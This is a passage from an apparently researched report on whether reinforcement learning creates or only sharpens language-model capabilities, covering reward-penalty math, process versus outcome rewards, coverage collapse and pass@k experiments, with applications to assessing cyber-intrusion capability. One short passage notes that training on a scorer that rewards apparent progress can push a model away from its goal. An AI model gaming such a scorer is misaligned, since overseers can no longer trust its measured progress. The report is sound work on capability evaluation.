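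Hence the notion of accessible support, what a model can produce within finite budgets. For Li and Liu, these budgets include a limit on how far training may move the model from its starting point. If post-training only makes behaviours within the accessible support more reliable, Li and Liu call it capability elicitation. If it brings new behaviours within reach, they call it capability creation. They distinguish four regimes:

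| Regime | What the base model does | What further training needs |
|---|---|---|
| Well covered | Produces the behaviour reliably under ordinary sampling. | Demonstrations or rewards that stabilise it. Both work about equally well. |
| Rare tail | Seldom succeeds at the first attempt, but does succeed within a large number of attempts. | A scorer that picks out the rare successes, so that training can make them common. |
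| Barrier | Has to get through a series of unlikely intermediate steps, and ordinary sampling rarely keeps the whole series intact. | A different way of generating attempts, through search, rewards for steps, tools or interaction with an environment. |
| Unsupported | Gives the behaviour no probability at all. | New information or structure, such as more data, stronger pretraining or another architecture. |

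Reinforcement learning results are easiest to misread when the behaviour was rare before training. Training can turn a behaviour that appeared once in a thousand attempts into the model's usual response, and the jump in test scores looks like a new capability. Li and Liu's test is to give the base model many more attempts and see whether it already succeeds. They also argue that a fair comparison between reward training and training on demonstrations would use demonstrations of the rare successes, selected by the same scorer. If the demonstrations are ordinary ones, any advantage of reward training may come from how the examples were selected.

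The boundaries between these regimes are less firm than they look in the table. Li and Liu accept that they depend on the base model, the sampling method, the scorer and the computing budget. For example, a behaviour that needs several unlikely steps and succeeds once in three million attempts is a rare tail for a laboratory that can run a hundred million attempts, but lies behind a barrier for one that can run only ten thousand. Strictly, no text belongs to the unsupported regime, because softmax gives every text a probability above zero. Li and Liu treat this regime as a limiting case and add that "unsupported does not mean impossible forever", only unreachable for a given base model, budget and training process.

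### How much reward a rare behaviour needs

When a reward method penalises departure from the base model, the size of the penalty determines how much reward a rare behaviour needs to become common. Write p₀(y) for the probability that the base model gives to response y, q(y) for the probability after training, and R(y) for the reward. Training then tries to maximise

Σ q(y)R(y) − β Σ q(y) log(q(y)/p₀(y)).

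The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when q equals p₀ and grows as q moves away from p₀. β sets the strength of the penalty for this divergence.

At the maximum, shifting a sliver of probability from one response to another cannot improve the total. The marginal value of probability must therefore be the same for every response. Differentiating the expression gives this marginal value as R(y) − β log(q(y)/p₀(y)) − β. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for q(y) yields

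q(y) = p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best attainable model is thus a reweighted version of the base model. When two responses a and b compete, Z cancels:

q(a)/q(b) = p₀(a)/p₀(b) · exp((R(a) − R(b))/β).

Suppose response a is a million times rarer than response b in the base model but earns 1 more unit of reward. It overtakes b when exp(1/β) exceeds a million, which happens when the penalty β falls below about 0.072. The change around that value is abrupt: a's share of the two responses' combined probability is about 2% at β = 0.1, 21% at 0.08, 62% at 0.07 and 99.8% at 0.05. Li and Liu use this to explain why behaviour can seem to change suddenly during reward training. If a developer lowers the penalty slightly, a response that nobody had noticed may become the normal one.

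If p₀(a) is zero, the product is zero for every β and every reward, however large. For any positive p₀(a), a small enough β suffices. The required β depends on rarity only through its logarithm, so a behaviour a trillion times rarer than its rival needs a β of about 0.036, half the earlier value.

The formula gives the optimum, but training may never reach it. An optimiser that could look up the reward of every possible response would arrive at q. Actual training only rewards responses that the model samples, and a response with a probability of one in a million takes about a million attempts to appear. Until it does, the updates are the same as if its reward were zero. The number of samples needed to find a behaviour therefore grows in proportion to its rarity, while the reward advantage it needs grows only logarithmically.

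### Stepping stones

The number of attempts needed to find a behaviour grows fastest when success requires several unlikely steps in a row. Suppose a task has five steps and a model gets each one right once in 20 tries. If the steps are independent, the model completes all five with probability (1/20)^5, or 1 in 3.2 million. When the scorer rewards only the final result, training needs 3.2 million attempts on average to reach its first success, and there is a 37% chance that the first 3.2 million attempts all fail.

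If the scorer gives credit for each correct step and the learner keeps that step, each one takes 20 tries on average and all five take about 100. Ten steps take about 200 tries this way, compared with about 10 trillion attempts when only the complete sequence earns credit.

Progress on each step must be both rewarded and retained. If the scorer rewards a correct first step but the model gets no better at that step, five correct steps in a row remain as rare as before. Search software retains progress by saving the intermediate state, while training retains it by making the correct step more likely. The step doesn't have to become certain. Once each of the five steps succeeds half the time, one in 32 complete attempts succeeds, which is often enough for training to work with a reward on the final result alone.

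By the same arithmetic, general improvement can bring a long task within reach even if nobody rewards that task. At 50% reliability per step, a 32-step task such as AISI's simulated intrusion would succeed once in about 4 billion attempts, but at 90% it would succeed once in 29. An intrusion is easier than this calculation suggests, because a wrong command seldom ends the attempt. The model also usually keeps control of a machine it has taken over while it works on the next one, so the environment preserves some of its progress. If the test environment counts completed steps, as AISI's does, anyone who wanted to train on it would already have a reward for partial progress.

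Rewarding intermediate steps requires a scorer that can distinguish progress from behaviour that only looks like progress. If the scorer rewards the latter, training will make it more common and may lead the model away from the goal.

### The base-model barrier

In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) prove a version of this contrast between rewarding results and rewarding steps. They study a simplified "linear autoregressive" language model, in which the internal features of the text are fixed and training adjusts only the final layer, which turns features into token scores. Each prompt has exactly one correct response of N tokens, and each token is one of k possibilities. Their main assumption is that some setting of the final layer's weights, scaled to length 1, scores the correct next token above every alternative by a margin of at least γ, as long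 as the preceding tokens are correct. Suitable weights therefore exist by assumption, and the theorems concern only how much training it takes to find them.

With an outcome reward, a response earns 1 if it is entirely correct and 0 otherwise. The basic update multiplies the reward by ∇log p, the direction that makes the response more likely, so a failed attempt changes nothing. Let α be the base model's chance of producing the correct response. On prompts where this chance is at least α, a variant of the method reaches a success rate of 1 − ε after about

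(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

reward queries, leaving out logarithmic factors. A query is one check of one response. The term with 1/α has a simple explanation: the learner corrects on the order of 1/γ² mistakes before it becomes reliable, and each correction requires it to find a right answer, which takes about 1/α attempts.

If α, the base model's chance of producing the correct response, is 1 in 100, reinforcement learning needs little compute to find that response. If the base model does no better than random guessing, α is k^(−N), where k is the number of possible tokens and N is the length of the response, so the compute needed grows exponentially with N. With 32 possible tokens and 128 positions, k^N is about 5 × 10^192.

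A model's average error over many prompts depends on the hard ones. Suppose the base model has at least a 1% chance of success on 90% of prompts and only guesses on the rest. Training can bring the error down to slightly above 10% with a number of queries proportional to 100. To get well below 10%, training has to improve on the prompts where the base model only guesses, and the number of queries needed jumps towards k^N. This number depends on what Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call the likelihood quantile. For an error target ε, it is the level of α that the base model fails to exceed on a fraction ε of prompts.

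They also show that a better algorithm would not remove the barrier. Any learner that has only the base model and outcome rewards needs essentially this many queries on some problems. Better pretraining on the same data does not help in the worst case either. With too few labelled examples to reach error ε directly, any pretraining method can leave the base model guessing on the hardest prompts. With somewhat more examples, ordinary training already reaches an error of about ε, so outcome rewards add little.

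With process rewards, the number of queries no longer grows exponentially with the length of the response. The scorer checks after each token whether the response so far is correct. As in the calculation with five steps, the algorithm tries tokens at one position until one passes, then keeps it and moves to the next position. This takes about (N·k + 1/ε)/γ² queries in the worst case, and N·k is only 4,096 for N = 128 positions and k = 32 possible tokens. The base model now needs a reasonable chance of finding just the next correct token, and even random guessing has a 1/k chance.

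Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also ran an experiment with these values of N and k. The prompts came in 32 clusters, and after pretraining the base model's chance of a correct response was below 10^−12 for 4 of the 32 cluster centres. Over 4,000 updates with 1,024 attempts each, outcome rewards left those four at essentially zero, while process rewards raised their average probability of success. Outcome rewards would be expected to fail here, since each cluster received only about 128,000 attempts. The more informative result is that progress on the other clusters did not carry over to these four, although all of them shared one set of weights.

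Several of the theorem's assumptions make the barrier higher than it would be for a real task. Many different command sequences can compromise a machine, so α for that task would be their combined probability. Ordinary post-training can also change every layer of a network, including the features that the theorem holds fixed. But the theorem also makes learning easier by assuming process rewards that are always accurate, and Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu leave open how to learn a scorer that provides them.

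The lower bounds also describe the worst case. They show that some problems require this much training, so a developer cannot cite them as proof that a particular dangerous capability does. The developer would need evidence that the base model's chance of success is tiny, that no part of the training rewards intermediate progress, and that easier tasks in the training data do not lead up to the capability. Even then, the correct response would remain possible because the algorithm mixes random guesses into its attempts, but finding it would take far more training than anyone could carry out.

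### How training can lose a good start

Training can fail even when α is favourable at the start. Most reward methods sample attempts from the current model, so each update also changes the chance of sampling the best response. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove that this chance can fall to almost nothing while the average reward rises, which they call coverage collapse.

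Their measure of coverage is the expected number of samples needed to obtain an optimal response, averaged over prompts, so lower numbers are better. The collapse occurs in REINFORCE, the basic method that GRPO and its relatives build on. The proof uses exact gradients, as if the model made infinitely many attempts before each update, so the collapse does not depend on bad luck in sampling. Each response also has its own adjustable score, so the collapse does not depend on interference between responses either.

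One of their examples has a single prompt and three kinds of response. The best response earns a reward of 1 and starts with a probability of 1/16. A rival earns 0.8 and starts at 1/3. A hundred worthless responses earn 0 and share the remaining probability. An exact gradient step changes the score of response y in proportion to

π(y) · (R(y) − average reward).

The average reward starts at about 0.33. The best response's reward exceeds this average by more than the rival's does, but the best response is much less common, so its score rises by only 0.042, while the rival's rises by 0.157. With a learning rate of 1, which Huang and colleagues use in this example, one step raises the average reward to about 0.36 but lowers the probability of the best response from 6.25% to 6.16%.

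The rival's lead is then self-reinforcing. As probability shifts from the worthless responses to the rival, the average reward approaches 0.8. The best response is now rare, so training raises its probability very slowly, and progress stalls for a long time. In this example training eventually recovered, but it reached an average reward of 0.99 only at step 7,364. With sampled attempts the stall could be worse. If every attempt in a group is the rival, the rewards are identical, so it is a zero-advantage group even though every attempt scored 0.8.

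In the theorem's construction, the best response starts with a probability of 1/6, and the rival's reward is closer to 1. It is 0.9997 if training has to end within 0.0001 of the maximum reward. During training, the probability of the best response drops below 1 in 10 billion, and recovery takes tens of billions of steps even at the highest learning rate the theorem covers. Sampling from the base model would produce the best response within about six attempts.

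This construction loses only 0.0003 in reward, so a developer watching the reward curve might see no problem. But responses with nearly equal scores can differ greatly in what they accomplish, for instance if the scorer gives nearly full marks to a solution that works only on easy cases.

A penalty for moving away from the base model does not prevent the collapse. In this construction, the response with the higher reward would gain on its rival relative to the base model at the optimum, as the reweighting formula predicts, but the problem is the path that training takes. For the model to end up within 0.0001 of the maximum, the penalty coefficient β can be at most about 0.0002. With so weak a penalty, even a billionfold drop in the probability of the best response changes its effective reward by less than 0.005, so the penalty counteracts the collapse significantly only once the collapse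 is severe.

Huang and colleagues' remedy is to penalise distance from a recent version of the model, called the reference, and to update the reference regularly. The penalty can then be strong, so each round makes only a small, well-behaved improvement. If the optimiser solved every round exactly, each round would multiply the probability of every response y by exp(R(y)/β) and rescale the results. After t rounds, the probabilities would be proportional to p₀(y)·exp(tR(y)/β), and the best response would have become more likely in every round. Huang and colleagues prove that when the rounds are solved accurately enough, the model's chance of giving an optimal response stays at least half the base model's on most prompts. In the example with three kinds of response, resetting the reference every 100 steps brought the average reward to 0.99 in 2,911 steps, and resetting it every 10 steps did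 so in 520. The training of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, also used periodic resets.

The collapse theorem concerns a case constructed to produce the problem, so it shows that a good start can be lost but not how often this happens. The full guarantees for the remedy assume fixed features and treat each response as a single unit, so they do not cover tasks with many rounds of interaction, such as network intrusions.

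Coverage collapse still matters when assessors interpret a failed test. A finished model may fail at a task that its base model performs once in six attempts, because training on a slightly different reward path made the behaviour too rare to sample in practice. Testing only the finished model would not reveal this. If the developer has also released the base model's weights, anyone can sample from them directly or restart training from them with a different method.

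## Experiments on whether reinforcement learning adds capabilities the base model lacked

To find out whether reinforcement learning has created a capability or only made a rare success common, Li and Liu propose giving the base model many more attempts. Several research groups have run such tests on both base and trained models. Some conclude that training only concentrates probability on solutions the base model could already produce, which they call sharpening. Others report expansion, where the trained model solves problems its base model never solved. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers count a problem as never solved after anywhere from 64 to 16,384 failed attempts, depending on the experiment.

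### How pass@k separates reliability from new ability

The measure behind these experiments is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. To estimate it, testers make n attempts, count the c successes, and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k attempts that contain only failures. Averaging over all the problems in a test gives a curve that rises with k.

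Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each in 5% of its attempts. If training raises both rates to 90%, the trained model leads by 85 points with one attempt, but both models score nearly 100% with 100 attempts, so their curves meet. If training instead raises one rate to 90% and lowers the other to 0.01%, the trained model leads by 45% to 5% with one attempt, but with 100 attempts the base model scores 99% and the trained model about 50%, so the curves cross. If the base model had no chance of solving the second problem, its curve would level off at 50%, and a model that had learned to solve that problem could pull further ahead as the number of attempts grew.

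A high pass@k score is useful in practice only if there is a way to pick out the correct answer from the failures. An attacker often has one, because an exploit that works gives access to the machine.

### Base models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started the current dispute. It compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer or runs tests on the model's code. The models had up to 32 billion weights and were tested on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-weight base model was ahead by about 9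 points at 128 attempts.

In one reinforcement learning run, the model's success rate on a single attempt at the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell. Both changes were possible because, after training, more problems had a success rate near 100%, but more also had a rate of zero.

A model with hundreds of attempts may guess a numerical answer without solving the problem, so Yue and colleagues read the correct responses to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the much harder AIME 2024 competition, the base model had one for 5 of 6 and the trained model for 4 of 6, leaving out one ambiguous case. These samples are small, but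 the programming results support the same conclusion, and a wrong program is unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

Yue and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that all of the trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model. Part of their evidence is perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is under a model, averaged per token. On two competition problems, the trained model's responses had no higher perplexity under the base model than the base model's own more typical responses.

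This is weak evidence for the stronger claim, because an average over all tokens can obscure a few decisive ones. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on five tokens, each of which the base model would choose once in 1,000 times. Compared with five tokens the base model was certain to choose, these raise the solution's perplexity by only about 3.5% but make the solution 10^15 times less likely. The base model might reach the same solution with different wording, but we can't tell from perplexity whether it does. The base model also solved nearly all the AIME 2024 problems that the trained model solved, which is stronger evidence.

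The result didn't depend much on the choice of algorithm. Yue and colleagues trained models with six reinforcement learning methods, and each left the trained model's pass@1 more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Sampling the trained model at a higher temperature, which makes its outputs more varied, helped a little but did not close the gap at large k.

### Questions gained and questions lost

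An average curve can hide changes in which questions a model solves. In one comparison, two models each solved 12 of 50 language questions, but only 10 of these were the same. In *The Invisible Leash?* (2025, revised October 2026), Wu, Xuan and colleagues therefore count gains and losses question by question. A gain is a question that only the trained model solved within the allowed attempts, and a loss is one that only the base model solved.

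Wu and colleagues mainly study ProRL, a series of small models trained with unusually long reinforcement learning and periodic resets of the reference model. They report that ProRL's developers argue that base models catch up only in specialised areas where they were already well trained, and that reinforcement learning can substantially extend reasoning elsewhere. Four of those developers also co-wrote *The Invisible Leash?*, which reaches a less favourable conclusion about ProRL.

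The second version of ProRL, with 1.5 billion weights, solved 48 questions that its base model did not, but failed 175 that the base model solved. Both models solved another 2,388, and neither solved 793. Each model had up to 8,192 attempts per question in mathematics and 2,048 in most other subjects. Sampling luck alone would produce about as many gains as losses, and a split of 175 to 48 is far too uneven for that.

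The ratio of losses to gains still makes training look worse at discovery than it was, because training had more questions to lose than to gain. The base model had solved 2,563 questions and failed on only 841. ProRL lost about 7% of the questions the base model had solved and gained about 6% of those it had failed. Some benchmarks left almost nothing to gain. For instance, the 1.5-billion-weight base model solved 99.6% of the MATH500 problems at the full budget.

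Every other model that Wu and colleagues tested also lost more questions than it gained, but the differences were smaller and some may be due to chance. Phi4-Reason-Plus, with 14 billion weights, gained 16 and lost 23. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time.

Results on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles, show that a single attempt can greatly understate what a model can solve. In the hard version of a graph-colouring task, the model must colour the points of a network so that connected points have different colours. The base model solved 12% of these questions in one attempt, and ProRL solved 96%. With 2,048 attempts per question, both reached 100%. Wu and colleagues show eight other tasks where both models solved every question when given up to 16,384 attempts.

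ProRL kept its lead over the base model at the largest number of attempts on three tasks, including a version of graph colouring with 20 vertices. The base model did better at that number on three others. In one of these, which involves counting the total number of legs in a group of animals, ProRL solved 28% of the questions with one attempt and the base model solved 4%. With 1,024 attempts, the base model solved 40% and ProRL solved 30%.

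Part of ProRL's original advantage on Reasoning Gym may have come from formatting. Its training included tasks from this collection, so it usually gave answers in the form the checking program expected, while the base model often didn't. When asked for a palindrome, for example, the base model might put spaces between the letters. Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and made the checker accept such variants before they compared the models, but they do not say how much of the original gap this removed. A safety test with a strict checker could similarly record a capability as absent because the model formatted its answer wrongly.

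Gains can also disappear as training continues. Wu and colleagues followed a 1.5-billion-weight model through 300 steps of another reinforcement learning method, allowing 256 attempts per question. On a set of olympiad problems, the model after 30 steps solved 13 that the starting model had missed, but missed 22 that the starting model had solved. After 300 steps, those counts were 5 and 61. On two other benchmarks, intermediate checkpoints solved more questions than the starting model, but the final one solved fewer.

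### A few decisions that the base model seldom makes

In the most recent test in this dispute, the base model again overtook the trained model when both were given many attempts. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained the 4-billion-weight model Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning and tested it on 120 AIME problems. Training raised the success rate on a single attempt from 10.3% to 19.8%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%. The results were similar for an 8-billion-weight model.

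To find out what had changed in the responses, Zhang and colleagues first tried to produce the improvement without training. They sampled from the base model's own distribution after raising each response's probability to the fourth power, which sharpens the distribution by making likely responses much more likely. On AIME 2025, the 4-billion-weight base model scored 13.8% with this method, about the same as when always choosing the most likely token, while the trained model scored 22.9%. Reinforcement learning therefore does more than sharpen the base model's distribution, because the reward also carries information about which responses are correct.

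Zhang and colleagues' second method runs both models side by side. It uses the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differ, and the base model's token everywhere else. The trained model supplies only about 4% of the tokens, but this recovered 90% of its advantage on a single attempt. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the advantage on its own. Most of the improvement came from later choices, which were hard to imitate by rule. When the researchers made the base model write "Wait" at set points, to copy the way the trained model pauses to check its work, the success rate fell to 4.5%.

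At 256 attempts, the combined system solved 67.5% of the problems, about six percentage points more than either model alone. Its lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model falls just short of significance (the 95% interval runs from −0.3 to 10.7 points). The trained model's choices were useful beyond the problems it could solve itself, apparently because the base model generated the rest of the response with more variety. Zhang and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove that training created new reasoning paths, since a finite number of attempts never reveals every path a model could take.

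An assessor who tests the base model and the trained model separately would miss what the two can do together. (Running both at every token costs more computing time, so the comparison is fair in the number of attempts but not in computing cost.)

### Tool use

Yue and colleagues suggested that their result might be partly due to mathematics problems giving a model no new information while it works, and that a model might discover more in training if it interacted with an environment over many turns. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a search tool. In a typical question, the model must find the nationality of a certain film's director. It has to search for the film first to get the director's name for its second search. If it is allowed only one search per attempt, more attempts cannot make up for the missing second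 search, although the model may already know the answer or guess it.

Zhai and colleagues therefore varied the number of search rounds as well as the number of attempts. They trained two versions of one 7-billion-weight model on the same 200 problems, one with demonstrations and the other with rewards for correct answers. Each model then made 64 attempts at each of 100 questions that required chained searches, with up to five searches per attempt. The starting model solved 77 questions, the demonstration-trained model 73 and the reward-trained model 81. With one attempt, the starting model had been slightly ahead of the reward-trained model, 36.3% to 33.5%. The reward-trained model's lead after 64 attempts suggests that reinforcement learning expanded the range of questions the model could solve.

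The difference between 77 and 81 comes from five questions gained and one lost, which is too few changes to rule out chance. If each change were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time. Zhai and colleagues found another five gains and one loss on questions that needed two independent searches. A split at least as uneven as the combined ten gains and two losses would occur by chance only about 4% of the time, which is suggestive. But this pooling was chosen after seeing the results, and it leaves out the mathematics questions, which had three gains and three losses. The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of training is stronger. On the chained searches, the reward-trained model solved nine questions that the demonstration-trained model did not, while the demonstration-trained model solved only one that the reward-trained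 model did not (p ≈ 0.02).

Zhai and colleagues define expansion as solving a question that the original model could not solve in any number of attempts, but they measure it with 64 attempts. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 53% chance of failing all 64. Expansion as they define it could hardly ever occur, because the original model gives almost every possible answer some probability.

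Zhai and colleagues describe a modest change. Both the original and the reward-trained model stopped benefiting after about two rounds of search, so training did not teach the model to carry out longer chains of searches. It seems to have made the model more likely to use existing strategies that more often led to a correct answer, mainly by improving how it reasoned about the text it found. They call this reweighting, which is close to what the other side means by sharpening. The two sides may largely agree about the mechanism but disagree about whether the result counts as a new capability.

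### Learning the steps and combining them

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that making a model more reliable at steps it can already do counts as giving it a new capability, because small gains on each step multiply over a long task, even if training never includes the whole task. In their example, raising the success rate per step from 30% to 70% lifts success on a five-step task from 0.24% to about 17%.

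Wang and colleagues invented algebraic systems that could not have appeared in any model's training data. One behaves like the moves of a Rubik's cube, and another like patterns in knitting. They rewarded models only for single operations and then tested them on problems with two to five operations. Success rates on the longer problems correlated with the product of the success rates on the individual steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96. The training also made some skills worse, including a few single operations, because it maximises the average reward over all problems.

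They treat a problem as outside a model's abilities if the model fails all 128 attempts. In the five-step example, the base model needs about 410 attempts on average to succeed once, so it would fail all 128 about 73% of the time. With the 2,048 attempts Wu and colleagues allowed for graph colouring, it would almost certainly succeed at least once. The same improvement would therefore usually count as expansion in the first experiment and as sharpening in the second.

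If a developer rewards a model only for the components of an intrusion, such as finding files, fixing code and configuring servers, testing the base model on complete intrusions may reveal little about what the model can do after training.

### Help from a teacher

Both sides largely agree that information from outside a model can help it solve new problems. Yue and colleagues compared a base model with two versions of it, one trained with rewards and the other trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. The version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored well above the base model on pass@k at every number of attempts.

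Cai and colleagues' 9.8-point gain at 256 attempts also relied on a teacher that supplied worked solutions before each round of reinforcement learning. The gain is an average over five models from three families, all with 7 or 8 billion weights, tested on two AIME competitions and MATH500.

The method depends on Cai and colleagues choosing problems of the right difficulty for the reward training, which they do after the worked solutions. If the model still fails on most problems after 256 attempts, they mix in easier ones, because training on the hardest alone would produce mostly zero-advantage groups. As the easier problems become routine, they move the difficulty range up. They then measure the model again, so the next round starts from its new limit.

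The three rounds used only about 60 worked solutions in total. Even so, the gain is weak evidence about what rewards alone can do, because the teacher supplied what the model had failed to find.

Demonstrations do not always widen what a model can do. Wu and colleagues trained one 7-billion-weight model on the same set of mathematics problems, once with demonstrations and once with rewards. On Minerva, the reward-trained version solved more problems in one attempt (40.8% against 36.0%), but the demonstration-trained version solved more in 256 attempts (66.9% against 55.2%). The search experiment by Zhai and colleagues had the opposite result, with demonstrations reducing the number of questions the model could solve. Those demonstrations followed a fixed pattern built from the dataset's annotations. After training on them, the model tried an average of only 15 different search sequences in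 64 attempts, down from 40. The quality and variety of the demonstrations may therefore matter more than the choice between demonstrations and rewards.

### How many failures count as "never"

A model can fail every attempt at a problem it is able to solve, though this is less likely with more attempts. The last column of the table gives the success rate per attempt at which a problem has a 50% chance of going unsolved and being counted as one the model can "never" solve.

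| Experiment | Attempts per problem | Success rate at which a problem goes unsolved half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues, search | 64 | 1 in 93 |
| Wang and colleagues, algebra | 128 | 1 in 185 |
| Cai and colleagues, mathematics | 256 | 1 in 370 |
| Wu and colleagues, mathematics with the smaller models | 8,192 | 1 in 11,800 |
| Wu and colleagues, largest puzzle budget | 16,384 | 1 in 23,600 |

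The experiments that report expansion mostly allow few attempts, while those that allow the most attempts find mostly sharpening. But the number of attempts does not explain every result. ProRL kept its lead on a few puzzles even when the most attempts were allowed, and 39 of the 48 questions it gained were outside mathematics. This gives some support to its developers' view that reinforcement learning can discover more in areas where the base model had less practice. Neither more attempts nor better reasoning helps much when success depends on a fact the model has never learned. Of the 805 questions that neither the first version of ProRL nor its base model solved, 329 came from a test of short factual questions.

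It is unclear how far these results apply to frontier models. The largest model in these comparisons had 32 billion weights, and most of the others had 1 to 14 billion. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more reinforcement learning would eventually take a model past its base model. ProRL's long training did not do so overall, but it tested only one recipe on a very small model. Several of the "base models" had also already had some post-training. ProRL started from a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so its comparison measures only what reinforcement learning added after that.

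Even if reinforcement learning only sharpens abilities the base model already has, that limit offers little protection. Suppose that breaking into a certain kind of server followed the same pattern as the hard graph colouring. The base model would get in eventually, but only the trained model would be reliable enough for an attacker who gets a single attempt. A developer who argues that training cannot go beyond the base model therefore still has to find out what the base model can do on rare occasions, which takes more than a hundred attempts.

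## How much a model's capabilities depend on the particular training run

A comparison between a base model and a trained version of it describes only one training run. If researchers repeated the training with different random starting weights or a different order of examples, the second model might acquire a skill that the first one lacks. In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Hebbar and Hubinger (2022) call a training process highly path-dependent if small changes during training cause large changes in the finished model, especially in how it handles inputs unlike its training data.

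When training has high path dependence, what a network learns early persists and shapes what it learns later. Once the network can do a task one way, it gets little further training signal to learn another. Repeated training runs would then produce several distinct kinds of model, and a test halfway through a run could often show which kind was forming. When path dependence is low, early differences disappear, either because later training overwrites them or because many paths lead to the same solution. Repeated runs would then produce models that behave alike, so the results of one run would be good evidence about the next.

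Hebbar and Hubinger are mostly agnostic about which view is right. A commenter on their post thought it likely that some training processes are highly path-dependent and others are not, and the person who replied agreed. Hebbar and Hubinger also acknowledge that the properties they group together might not always occur together. For example, reruns might all produce similar models, even though a deliberate change early in training could produce a different one.

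### Equal scores and different behaviour

The direct way to test how much a model's capabilities depend on the training run is to repeat the same training many times. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the training examples. On the standard test they scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

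A second test used sentence pairs on which shortcuts give wrong answers. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", although the words are the same. The copies scored anywhere from 0% to 66.2% on these swaps, where guessing would give 50%. A copy that treats shared words as a sign of implication does well on ordinary examples but gets every swap wrong. The copies were reasonably consistent on the other five of the test's six categories, so only some of their behaviour depended on chance in training.

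BERT is old and small, and the BERT runs shared all their pretraining. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) repeated pretraining for a different language model, Pythia, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. It added nine runs to the existing one at each size, with new starting weights and new batches of the same text. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across the runs of each size. Only two of the fifty runs stood out, both at the largest size, and both had sudden spikes in their training error.

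The runs agreed much less on individual answers. On two science tests, agreement between runs settled at about 0.5 on Cohen's κ, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the models choose evenly among four options, two runs agree by chance 25% of the time, so a κ of 0.5 means they give the same answer to about 62.5% of the questions. Two models with the same score can therefore differ considerably in which questions they get right.

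Reruns published in 2026 mostly show the same contrast at larger sizes. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports three reinforcement learning runs per setting on programming tasks, each with a different random seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices). The standard deviation between runs was at most about 0.5 percentage points for a model with 32 billion weights, and 0.7 to 1.0 points for one with 7 billion. Overall scores at these sizes seem to depend little on the run.

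Narrower measurements vary more between training runs. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) studied models trained on strings of matching brackets before ordinary text. In three runs with 3 billion weights, this raised the average test score by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. The effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a researcher with a single run might have concluded that the brackets harmed grammar or helped it. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) found that much smaller models with the same setup sometimes learned more efficiently in one run and less efficiently in another.

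A finding can be statistically significant within one run and still not hold for the recipe. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of whether models reason faithfully, compares two reward schemes with three runs each. Under the scheme that rewarded accuracy, its measure of "behavioral dependence" was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each result was significant against that run's own controls, but one had the opposite sign from the other two. More test questions would not have helped, because they reduce uncertainty about one finished model, not about what the recipe produces. For one fine-tuning recipe, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) estimates a sampling error of about ±3.4 points on a 1,000-question test, and variation between training runs roughly twice as large.

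### Two clusters behind a sudden jump

These differences matter more for safety because, for some skills, runs form two separate groups instead of clustering around an average. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each model size, they trained 200 models that differed only in random seed. At many sizes, one group of runs could add the longer numbers and another largely failed, with few in between.

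This bears on a long dispute about "emergent" capabilities, which seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the most common score jumped at a particular size, while the share of runs that learned the skill rose gradually. Suppose that a run with some skill scores 90% on a test, a run without it scores 5%, and larger models are more likely to acquire it:

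| Model size | Share of runs that acquire the skill | Average score over many runs |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 10% | 13.5% |
| Second | 30% | 30.5% |
| Third | 60% | 56% |
| Largest | 90% | 81.5% |

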